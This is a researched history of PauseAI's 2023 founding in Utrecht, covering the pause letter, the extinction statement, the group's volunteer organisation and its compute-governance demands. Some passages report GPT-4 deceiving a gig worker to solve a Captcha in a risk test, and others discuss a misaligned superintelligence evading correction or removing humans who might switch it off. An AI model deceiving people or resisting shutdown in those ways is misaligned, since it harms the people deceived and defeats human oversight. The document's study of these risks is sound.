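# The founding of PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 and its first protests

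## The pause letter of March 2023 and what it left undone

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying group that wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems until somebody knows how to build them safely. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in Utrecht in the spring of 2023. It has since become an international organisation with national chapters. PauseAI US, which is legally separate, campaigns for the same cause.

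The idea of a pause was already in the news when Meindertsma started PauseAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology since 2014, had published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months, but the companies did not stop.

### Language models and GPT-4

A large language model is a program that produces text, and its rules come from training rather than from developers writing them by hand. Developers set up a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, feed it a large share of the text on the internet, and have computers change the numbers repeatedly until the function gets good at predicting the next word. This computation, called the training run, uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and happens before customers use the model. People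 in the field call the most capable general models at any given time frontier models, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

The training run is the obvious target for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because it is expensive and takes a long time. In 2023, only a handful of companies could afford a frontier run.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, while the public was still getting used to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had come out the previous November and had more than 100 million users by January, and in February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife, as Murray (2023) recalled when the letter appeared. GPT-4 was clearly more capable than earlier models. It passed a simulated bar exam in OpenAI's own evaluation, and Microsoft researchers with early access wrote a paper titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. OpenAI also published a long document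 on the model's risks. The document described a test that got a lot of attention, in which testers prompted GPT-4 to trick a gig worker into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. But OpenAI gave no details of how it had built the model. Akhil (2023) pointed out in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the institute's newsletter, that this broke with normal practice.

### Alignment and existential risk

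Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what people intend. This is difficult because developers train a system by rewarding good outputs, not by writing goals into it, and they cannot tell what it has learned by inspecting its billions of numbers. A model can do well throughout training and then behave differently in a situation that training never covered. With the chatbots of early 2023, this was mostly embarrassing. The greater worry is about systems more capable than the people checking them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that if ten kindergartners bring in a corporate chief executive to solve their problems, the children do not control the executive in any real sense. Aguirre thought it an open question whether the problem has a solution at all.

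An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be horrific, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. The argument that AI poses an existential risk is roughly this: several companies openly aim to build systems that match or beat people at almost any task, nobody knows how to align such a system, and if a misaligned one could outmanoeuvre the people trying to correct it, they might not get a second attempt. The companies' aim was on record in 2023, but the last step was disputed, and many people in the industry were unconvinced. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called debating extinction by superintelligence "an absurd use of our time".

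### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and published on 29 March, asked all AI labs to immediately pause training any model "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

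Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that everyone followed them. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Work below the threshold could continue, as could the use of models already on the market.

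The weak part of the letter was its threshold, because "more powerful than GPT-4" is imprecise. Two days after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause "could, for example" cover runs above some limit. It gave no figure, and OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4 that an outsider could not have set one with much confidence.

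The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Signatories who had not been consulted first heard of the letter when they were asked to sign it.

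Early counts of the letter's signatures differ, so it is hard to tell how many people signed and how fast. Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 names on 29 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* put the figure above 2,000 a couple of days later, while the institute's newsletter of 31 March gave more than 30,000. The most likely explanation is a backlog of unpublished signatures. The letter had leaked before its launch, pranksters had added people who never signed, and the institute had tightened its checks, so the newsletter probably counted submissions while the press counted published names. The institute gave the same "more than 30,000" in September, and its page now shows 31,810, so fewer than 2,000 people have signed since the six months ran out.

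### What the labs did

No major lab announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to a direct answer at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April. He said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also agreed with parts of the letter and, according to Business Insider, said OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it.

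By Altman's account, OpenAI might not start a bigger training run for some time, so it might do roughly what the institute wanted without having agreed to anything. But nobody outside the company could verify this, and OpenAI could change its mind at any time.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the matter "sort of a collective action problem". A company that stops alone loses ground to those that carry on, so each waits for the others. In May, well within the six months, Pichai told Google's annual developer conference that the company's next big model, Gemini, was "still in training" (Google, 2023). The letter's threshold was a poor one, because nobody could be sure whether Gemini breached it until the model was finished and tested against GPT-4.

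Others objected that the pause would fail even if the American labs wanted it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead. The institute answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That is a fair defence of a six-month pause, but it gets weaker the longer the pause lasts, and it doesn't work for a halt with no end date, which PauseAI would soon ask for. Mollman reported that Musk told a conference in June he had never expected anyone to agree and had wanted to say it "for the record".

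When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) collected verdicts from prominent signatories. Bengio was fairly upbeat about governments' openness to dialogue, but the psychologist Gary Marcus was not: "No new laws have passed." In an interview that month, reposted by AIPressRoom, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation". He counted the letter a success by that measure, though the companies were "still going full steam ahead". The institute had written in the letter's first week that it could help build political will, which suggests that this goal was not chosen after the fact. But the same text said the institute's "central hope" was for the companies to stop and coordinate. A year after publication, Aguirre (2024) conceded in *The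 Pause Letter* that this had not happened: "If anything they have sped up."

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 a different nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. It was a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023).

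The statement made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of the three leading labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed. Bengio and Russell signed both the pause letter and the statement. Musk and Wozniak, who had signed the letter, did not sign the statement, and neither did anyone at Meta.

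The labs came on board in May mostly because the new statement didn't ask for a pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reported the reasoning of Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, that longer statements can bury the main message and "people might object to small details". That is true, but the pause was not a small detail. Without it, Hinton could sign and still think a pause unworkable, and Altman could sign and continue his work. By the end of May, the industry's leaders were close to a consensus that AI might kill everyone, but they had not agreed to do anything in particular about it.

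### The charge of distraction

The most persistent criticism of both texts came from researchers who study the harm AI already does. The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days, its listed authors Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, together with Margaret Mitchell, had rejected the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they traced the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign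 citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have."

The first complaint is that time ministers spend on superintelligence is time not spent on biased software or disinformation. The second is that talk of godlike machines benefits the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. Meyer suspected that this was part of the extinction statement's appeal to Altman and Anthropic's leaders, since the statement committed them to nothing.

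The institute replied that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its own work on the EU's AI Act and on rules against misleading claims about AI. Hendrycks likewise argued that industry and governments should deal with misinformation and malicious use now and also address the risk of extinction. Meyer asked Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who had signed the statement, whether it might draw attention away from climate change. McKibben had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

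The reply works better for the letter than for the statement. The letter's proposals for liability, audits and watermarks would help against harms that exist today, and the institute's list of worries opened with propaganda and lost jobs. The extinction statement can't be defended this way, because it contains one risk and no policy. The dispute about attention depends on what extinction displaces when it makes the front page, which could be present-day AI harms or something unrelated to AI. Both sides mostly asserted an answer in these exchanges, and the argument carried over to PauseAI.

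### Thirty thousand names and no organisation

Someone frightened by the letter in March 2023 could do very little. The institute's newsletter asked supporters to read the letter, share it with friends and family, and sign it, all of which takes ten minutes. There was no group to join or event to attend.

The institute was not set up for that kind of work. It had begun by funding research and bringing academics and companies together, and Aguirre told Filan that it took on more of an advocacy role only starting with the letter. Its staff published policy recommendations in April 2023, and by September they were asking for compulsory registration of large computing resources and for licences that developers would get only by proving their systems safe. They also drew up a list of questions and urged the public to put them to AI companies. This was expert lobbying with some publicity, and the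 people who had signed the letter were an audience for it.

The institute also wanted governments to step in if the labs did not pause "quickly", but it set no deadline and did not specify who would decide that time was up or which government should act first. On the day of the letter's release, Fortune quoted a critic who thought the idea should be dropped because no moratorium was realistic without government enforcement. Meindertsma drew the opposite conclusion and started a group to demand that enforcement.

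## How Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI and organised its volunteers

In the spring of 2023 Joep Meindertsma was 31 and ran Ontola, a Dutch software firm that aims to give people more control over their data. *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a long interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, introduces him as a database engineer. He had also co-founded Argu, an open-source e-democracy platform meant to involve people in decision-making, and was developing Atomic Data, a standard for modelling and exchanging data.

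Meindertsma had a background in databases and online participation and was new to activism. He set up PauseAI much like an open-source project, in which the code is public and strangers online improve whichever parts interest them.

### Seven years of detached interest

Meindertsma's worry about AI began with Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the Politico article *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, Volpicelli (2023) traced it to a talk by Bostrom. Van Heezik (2023), in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* in the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, likewise reported that Meindertsma credited Bostrom's lectures. Some later accounts instead name Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Meindertsma may also have read.

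Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, from 2003, is about an AI, far cleverer than people, that is told to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI has nothing against people, but its harmless-sounding goal gives it two reasons to get rid of them all. They might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms it could turn into more. For about seven years Meindertsma, like many others, found the idea fascinating but carried on with his work as usual.

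Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that AI safety had been an interesting but abstract topic to him. He thought that if anything went wrong, it would not happen in his lifetime or to his family, and that it was "somebody else's problem to fix". After OpenAI released GPT-3 and GPT-4, he began to believe that it could happen to him, and soon. Around the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, he cried every few days for roughly two months. He later called this grief and compared it to being diagnosed with a dangerous disease. He was frustrated that other people could accept the risk in an argument and carry on as before, though he had done the same for the previous seven years.

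Volpicelli puts the turning point slightly earlier, at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Meindertsma says it became emotional for him with GPT-4, which fits better with the first signs of PauseAI appearing in April 2023. If his two months of grief began with GPT-4's launch, he was still grieving when he took the group public.

### The decision to stop work

Meindertsma put his job on hold to work on the group full time. Khatsenkova quoted his reasoning in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, a Euronews article that June. He thought there was a real chance that someone would invent a superintelligent machine "in the next couple of months", so he decided to "stop focusing on my database thing". He kept his ties to the firm, and the podcast's producers still introduced him as Ontola's chief executive in April 2024.

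Nobody invented a superintelligent machine that summer. In November, according to van Heezik, Meindertsma thought an AI capable of ending humanity might exist within a year, and that year also passed without one. But a "real chance" is not a prediction that something will happen. He told Clearer Thinking that the chance of the next training run producing a dangerous system was already above 1 per cent, and that this was reason enough to pause. That argument could still hold even though no such system had appeared by either date. His sense that only months might remain helps explain why he went public so quickly, with little more than a chat server and a website.

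### April or May

Accounts of when PauseAI began differ by about a month. PauseAI's *About Us* dates its founding in Utrecht to May 2023, and Khatsenkova also put the launch in May. But on 24 May, Volpicelli wrote that Meindertsma had launched the group "a month ago", which would be late April.

Meindertsma was probably building PauseAI's website by the middle of April 2023. He first kept its code under his personal account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The instructions for adding a page to the website include a sample post dated 14 April 2023. This is weak evidence, since the date could be made up, but people tend to type the current date in such examples.

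Meindertsma seems to have started with a Discord server, an online community with separate chat channels for separate topics. Volpicelli describes it as Meindertsma's first step. Will Petillo, a volunteer who joined later that year, understood that Meindertsma had acted because nobody was making a sustained effort to bring about what the pause letter asked for. If he was right, Meindertsma set up the server after the letter came out in late March, although Petillo admitted that he did not know the early history exactly.

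Meindertsma most likely read the letter at the end of March, opened the server within a few weeks, had started a website by mid-April, and launched PauseAI publicly in May. The May date that PauseAI uses is when outsiders could first have noticed it.

On the web page for a protest at Microsoft's offices in Brussels on 23 May, PauseAI (2023) asked volunteers to sign up through Discord, linked to a code of conduct for protesters, and supplied a press release in Dutch and English about "the new PauseAI movement". PauseAI now describes Brussels as its first public action, but the PauseAI protest list includes earlier protests outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The group was about a month old and already had supporters willing to protest in three cities.

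### The foundation came later

None of this needed a legal body, and Meindertsma probably did not register one in the Netherlands until 2024. The Dutch entity, Stichting PauseAI, is a foundation, which under Dutch law has a board but no members. The obvious alternative was an association, whose members can vote on how it is run. The volunteers whom journalists called "members" therefore have no automatic right to vote on how the foundation is run.

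PauseAI's *Legal information* lists the foundation's registration number and Utrecht address, but not its registration date. It gives registration dates of 28 December 2023 for the British company and 24 January 2024 for the American one. The foundation's first policy plan covers 2024 and 2025, and its first financial year ends on 31 December 2025. Both details suggest that Meindertsma registered the foundation in 2024, after the group's first round of protests, but they do not show which month.

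The foundation's stated goal is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI". Meindertsma became chairman, with Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Otto Barten as secretary. None of them receives a salary for board work, though they can claim expenses. The foundation's plan consists mostly of work the volunteers were already doing, such as organising protests and writing articles. The newer parts are raising donations, applying for grants, selling merchandise and passing funds on to other projects.

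In May 2023 PauseAI told Volpicelli that it had no backing from interest groups or sponsors. This mattered because critics suspected that rich technology investors were behind the talk of extinction. Van Heezik makes a version of this argument about the wider movement, and points out that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was sponsoring the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that Barten had founded. Ruben Dieleman, one of the five protesters in Brussels, worked there. PauseAI could truthfully say that it had no sponsors, even though some of the people around it did. The connection is through colleagues, and Van Heezik does not show that anybody paid for PauseAI's protests or chose its demands. Van Heezik also warns against reading the money as proof of a conspiracy.

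### Giving people something to do

When Meindertsma told people that AI might kill everyone, some called it science fiction, others said they would rather not think about it, and some said it would not matter because everyone would be dead. He thought these answers were coping mechanisms, and that people turned to them partly because they saw nothing they could do.

The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, compared learning about existential risk from AI to learning that a clothes shop sells the products of child labour. The shopper may deny it or feel guilty but can at least shop elsewhere, while someone who learns about AI risk has no equivalent option. Meindertsma agreed, and told Clearer Thinking that PauseAI was an attempt to give people something to do. People may be more willing to believe bad news if they can act on it.

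Meindertsma's account of denial is plausible, but he offered no test of it. One problem is that a task can make people feel better without reducing the risk. He would presumably answer that letters and protests do work, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

The theory explains why he wanted so many different tasks. He first wanted to get people into what he called an "act" mode, which initially meant contacting their politicians. By the time of the podcast, he was suggesting that designers make posters, good writers email their representatives, people with policy ideas help draft policy, and people with technical backgrounds work on alignment. He was "pretty sure 99% of people could help out in some way."

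PauseAI has since included "Anyone can contribute" among its values. Many AI safety organisations rely only on paid staff, and PauseAI wanted the willing volunteers they had no place for. It also had little choice but to use volunteers, because it had no funding to hire staff.

### An open server and a weekly meeting

The fullest description of how the server worked comes from Petillo, in Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo* (2025). Petillo had been a teacher, a paralegal, a semiconductor engineer and a video game programmer, and had no background in activism. He saw a link on Twitter about a protest in California and worried that it would backfire. He joined the server about six months after it began, by his estimate, partly to argue with its members. He found they had thought about the matter more than he expected, and he stayed.

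Newcomers could join with one click and without an interview. Anyone could read and write in the channels, though moderators could ban trolls. A weekly action meeting, open to anyone, took place in a public voice or text channel, where people described what they had done in the past week and asked for help if they needed it. Private channels for the leadership were added later.

The weekly meeting was the closest thing PauseAI had to management. Volunteers could decline tasks, but anyone who attended each week would eventually have to report whether they had done anything. An organiser may not be able to put much more pressure than mild embarrassment on volunteers who have other jobs and no contract.

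The website worked in a similar way. To add a page, a volunteer wrote a text file and submitted it through GitHub, and once somebody approved it, the page went online automatically. Programmers are used to this process, but most other people would find it confusing. This was less of a problem in 2023 than it might seem because, according to Meindertsma, most members either worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. He also said that the group was trying to become more diverse.

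PauseAI's guide to organising a protest lists many tasks for volunteers to share. Its sample file name contains a date in October 2023, so it probably comes from that autumn or later. Someone has to choose a place and date that fit the demand, write a press release and send it to journalists a day or two before the protest. Others make signs with thick markers and avoid swear words, which newspapers tend not to print. Volunteers hand out flyers near the site, ideally exactly a week before the protest and at the same hour, because people who pass by weekly may be there again on the day. Someone who isn't protesting takes the photographs and should crop them closely to make the crowd look bigger. The guide also includes drinks for everyone afterwards.

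PauseAI includes drinks because it treats friendship as part of the work, and volunteers who have made friends are more likely to come back. Most of these jobs, though, have to be done in one city on one day. The chat server could provide templates, advice and refunds for printing, but its members were scattered across several countries, so there might not be ten people available in Utrecht.

### What protesters promise

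Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest agrees to a code of conduct. It existed in some form by May 2023, since the page for the Brussels protest linked to it, though PauseAI may have changed the wording since. The PauseAI code has eight points:

- **Nonviolence:** no physical or verbal aggression, and no provoking others into it.
- **Respect:** for fellow protesters, police and bystanders, including those who disagree.
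- **Safety:** following safety rules and reporting hazards or threatening behaviour.
- **Inclusivity:** welcoming people from other backgrounds and listening to them.
- **Solidarity:** avoiding anything that could undermine the movement's message or reputation.
- **Compliance with laws:** obeying all applicable laws, and obeying the police unless their instructions conflict with the protester's rights or safety.
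- **Responsibility:** reporting breaches of the code to the organisers or other authorities.
- **Action over doom:** talking about solutions instead of dwelling on catastrophe.

The sixth point of PauseAI's code restricts the group the most, because it rules out breaking the law on purpose. Many nonviolent protest movements do so by blocking roads or sitting in lobbies until the police carry them out. The last point turns Meindertsma's theory of denial into a rule for how to talk to strangers.

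In its guide for organisers, PauseAI argues that most people support peaceful protest and that protest does not backfire unless it turns violent. This is a good reason to avoid violence but not necessarily to obey the law, since a sit-in can be both peaceful and illegal. The argument for staying legal is mainly about reputation. The organisers write that "some people already think we're crazy", so protesters should take extra care not to confirm that impression. Protesters who tell passers-by that future AI could end the human race already have a credibility problem, and an arrest might make it worse.

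People also risk less by joining a lawful protest. Even at a legal demonstration in Brussels, one of the five protesters, a robotics student, would not give Volpicelli his name. PauseAI drew on programmers and students, many of whom might want jobs in the industry, and it would probably have shrunk if it had asked them to risk arrest. But small, polite protests are easy to ignore, and the American group Stop AI later chose civil disobedience instead.

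### A Dutch petition with less extinction in it

Meindertsma also tried to gain credibility by helping to start a Dutch petition in June 2023 that asked politicians to take control of AI. Its signatories included the columnists Bas Heijne and Sander Schimmelpenninck. He told van Heezik that his first draft had focused more on existential risk, but that fewer people would have signed it. The organisers therefore shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

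The Dutch digital rights groups Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom still refused to sign. Van Heezik said this was because such organisations strongly object to talk of extinction. In the magazine, Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, repeated the criticism that such talk is a distraction and added that it helps companies avoid regulation. Meindertsma saw no conflict and said that people who worry about extinction also care about the other dangers.

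He may be right about those people, but a petition has limited room, and somebody has to decide what goes first. The petition also conflicts somewhat with a value that PauseAI now lists under "Honesty", which is that the group does not sugarcoat its message. Any petition with many signatories involves compromise, and Meindertsma was open with the magazine about his. Still, in June 2023 he judged that the message he had put his job on hold for would lose him signatures, and he was probably right.

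### How many members

Volpicelli counted about 140 people on the Discord server on 24 May 2023. In June, Khatsenkova reported that the group had nearly 300 members. Meindertsma later told Clearer Thinking that the server had "like 800 people". That interview came out in April 2024, but Meindertsma says in it that the pause letter was about nine months old, so the figure dates from around December 2023.

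If all three figures count the same thing, the group doubled within a few weeks, then grew less than threefold over the next six months or so. The faster growth coincided with its first protests and with the extinction statement of 30 May, when AI risk was widely covered in the news. These events may have contributed to the growth, but three round numbers are not enough to establish its cause.

The member counts are also a poor measure of how much work anyone did. Joining was free and took a click, and an account stays in the total until its owner leaves the server or a moderator removes it. Members didn't have to attend meetings or even agree with a pause, so Petillo would have counted as one while he was there to argue.

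Protest attendance and message traffic are better measures of the group's activity than the number of accounts. Meindertsma said in the same interview that the largest protest so far had drawn perhaps 20 people, or one for every 40 of the server's 800 accounts. However, the account holders lived in many countries and could not all have attended the same protest. PauseAI later stated in its legal information that the server averaged 100 messages a day. If the server still had at least 800 accounts, that is at most one message a day for every eight accounts, and a few dozen people could have written them all.

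### The founder and the chat

Petillo's memory of the server is consistent with those numbers. He told Into AI Safety that when he arrived, Meindertsma was "doing some stuff", while everyone else helped a little but mostly chatted and gave moral support. He was speaking in May 2025, well over a year later, so he may have misremembered some details. But by then he was volunteering for PauseAI close to full time and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

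Much of the other evidence also suggests that Meindertsma did a lot of the work himself. He approached the Politico journalist in Brussels and arranged a meeting with a European Commission official, which was then postponed. He kept the website's code under his own name, helped to start the petition and gave the interviews. After PauseAI had divided its volunteers into teams, it still listed him as leader of the social media team.

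The protests are the exception, because each has a set date and place and needs somebody nearby to turn up with the signs. Meindertsma can hardly have run the Melbourne protest of 16 June 2023 from Utrecht. Work without a deadline, such as answering the press or maintaining the website, could always wait for him.

An open server makes this worse because talking is the easiest thing to do there, and a person can feel like a member of a movement after discussing AI policy for an hour a day. PauseAI's organisers evidently noticed this, and their list of values now warns against "the comfort of just talking about things".

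Petillo was fairly passive at first. He worked on a tool for testing the safety of algorithms, drawing on his experience with video games, and filmed interviews with alignment researchers. He turned to advocacy when he concluded that good technical ideas would achieve nothing as long as the money and the rules favoured something else. By 2025 he led PauseAI's onboarding team, which meets new members and finds them something to do.

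## What PauseAI asked for in 2023, and the objections

PauseAI first called on governments, and the EU in particular, to organise a summit about the risks of AI, where they could agree on a pause. It made this request in the press release for its Brussels protest on 23 May 2023.

PauseAI argued that governments had to make AI companies stop because no company would do so voluntarily. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. This was the collective action problem that Pichai had described. Governments faced a similar problem, since a country that halted its own labs would fall behind countries that didn't. PauseAI therefore wanted governments to meet and agree to pause together. The pause would last "until we are sufficiently prepared", giving people time to write laws, work on alignment and get used to the technology.

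People in the AI industry and the US government have since made the same two points about competition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The US Treasury also made the point about countries, in a remark quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

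The last step is the weakest, because governments that meet at a summit still have the same reasons to race afterwards unless they have agreed on a way to catch and punish cheats. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks such a deal could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. In May 2023 PauseAI had no proposal for one, and its press release contained no threshold, inspections or outline of a treaty.

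### The article with Otto Barten

Meindertsma filled in some of the gaps that summer in an article he wrote with Otto Barten, the director of the Existential Risk Observatory. They observe that AI research is itself a job an AI could do. Once a system matches people across a broad range of mental work, it could build a better system, which could then build an even better one. This loop, which they call an intelligence explosion, might end in a superintelligence that outsmarts people as easily as people outsmart insects. Like the AI in Bostrom's paperclip example, it could wipe out humanity without meaning any harm, much as people have wiped out many animal species as a side effect of growing food.

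The labs hoped to solve this with alignment. Barten and Meindertsma objected that nobody could reliably align even the neural networks of 2023. They also asked whose values the labs would use. Sam Altman and a textile worker in Bangladesh may want quite different things from a superintelligence, and Barten and Meindertsma doubted that any existing political system could settle the matter.

They proposed instead that governments ban the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Regulators would judge this from the amount of computation used in training and adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The United States and Britain, where the leading labs were, could each impose the ban "on very short notice". A treaty could follow at the summit Britain was planning for the autumn, preferably with China taking part.

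In its May press release, PauseAI had treated a national pause as hard to achieve because no country wants to go first. Meindertsma now wanted two countries to do so together. This is more practical, since two governments can act sooner than the whole UN, but both would have to accept the disadvantage that PauseAI had expected countries to refuse. Barten and Meindertsma answered that politicians had barely begun to take extinction seriously, and that measures that looked unrealistic could "rapidly gain support" once they did.

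The article also drew an objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risk. The article had compared a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which nobody can predict his moves but everybody can predict the result. A commenter pointed out that a weak player can beat the best chess program if the program starts without its queen, and that Carlsen's reputation rests on a long record of games, while nobody has fought a war against an AI. Another reader replied that an AI that has absorbed most of the world's information would start with an advantage. The first commenter was right about the analogy. But the case for a pause only requires a decent chance that people would lose, so the article didn't need to state flatly that "we lose".

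### The proposal of October 2024

PauseAI's fuller proposal dates from well after its first protests. In the 9 October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) asks all UN member states to sign a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve large training runs before they start and finished models before release.

Under PauseAI's proposal, developers could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI counts a model as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its capabilities are likely to exceed GPT-4's. The first two criteria put figures on a threshold that the pause letter had left vague, but the third is still vague. Even below this threshold,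 developers could release a model only after independent testers had found no dangerous capabilities in it. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as those that help doctors spot cancer in scans.

PauseAI suggests that developers should need approval for training runs above, for example, a billion parameters, a thousandth of the figure in the ban. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was above that threshold. Meindertsma had told Clearer Thinking that PauseAI wanted to pause only the largest models. That is true of the ban, but a billion-parameter approval rule would require many university labs to apply for permits.

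PauseAI wants developers to need permission before training a model because Meindertsma did not trust checks before release. He understood President Biden's 2023 executive order to require companies to test models before releasing them, which he thought was good but insufficient. A company could still create a dangerous model, and someone could steal it from the company's servers or leak it, as happened with Meta's Llama. Testers also miss things, and users later connect models to tools that give them abilities the testers never examined.

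He also saw some merit in a plan by ControlAI, another campaign group, to give one international organisation the sole right to build frontier models. He thought this would probably be much safer than a race, but understood why people worried about giving one organisation that much power.

PauseAI kept the pause letter's line at GPT-4 and changed almost everything else:

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | PauseAI, 2023 to 2024 |
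|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Labs first, and governments if the labs don't | Governments, through a treaty |
| How long | At least six months | No fixed end |
| Which systems | Anything more powerful than GPT-4 | The same, with figures in the 2024 version |
| What ends it | Mainly the calendar | Proof or agreement that training is safe |

The last row matters most. The letter would let labs resume training after six months even if nobody had learned anything, while PauseAI would keep training paused until somebody shows that it is safe to continue. This shifts the burden of proof to the developers, which is what most of the objections to PauseAI's demand are about.

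### Policing a pause through chips

A training ban does little if nobody can detect a breach. Software is easy to copy and hide, but a frontier training run needs chips that only a few companies can make. Meindertsma explained on the podcast that Nvidia supplied nearly all the chips for training large models, TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan, and TSMC got its machines from ASML in the Netherlands. He exaggerated when he said that basically all of TSMC's hardware comes from ASML, because a chip factory buys equipment from many suppliers. But ASML is the only company that makes machines that can print the finest circuits, so the supply chain still depends on it.

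Compute governance means controlling AI development by tracking or restricting these chips. Sellers would record who buys the chips so that regulators know where the large collections are. Inspectors would visit those data centres to check what the owners are running. PauseAI's 2024 proposal adds monitoring of electricity use, rewards for whistleblowers and chips that report their own location. Meindertsma thought that a fine would not stop a determined developer and that governments therefore had to make the hardware hard to get.

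This is the most convincing part of the demand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, also relies on limiting computation and tracking chips. According to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, signatories to the current draft would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and forbid any above 10²⁴, a tenth of PauseAI's figure.

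Any limit on training computation goes out of date, because better algorithms get the same ability out of less computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would apply it to more people. PauseAI expected that someone would eventually be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer, and that inspecting data centres would then achieve nothing. It therefore suggested that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, as they do with illegal pornography, and limiting how fast computer hardware improves. Barten and Meindertsma had also wanted new consumer hardware to be made unusable for large-scale training.

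These are huge additions. In 2023 the pause would have inconvenienced a handful of rich companies, but if it lasted long enough, governments would be censoring computer science papers and capping the speed of ordinary computers. PauseAI deserves some credit for spelling this out, but few people who support a pause in opinion polls can have had it in mind.

### "Half of AI researchers"

PauseAI opened its press release by telling journalists that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 per cent chance that superhuman AI will mean the end of humanity. It asked, "Would you board an airplane" if half the engineers thought it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing?

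The statistic matches AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17 per cent) replied. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

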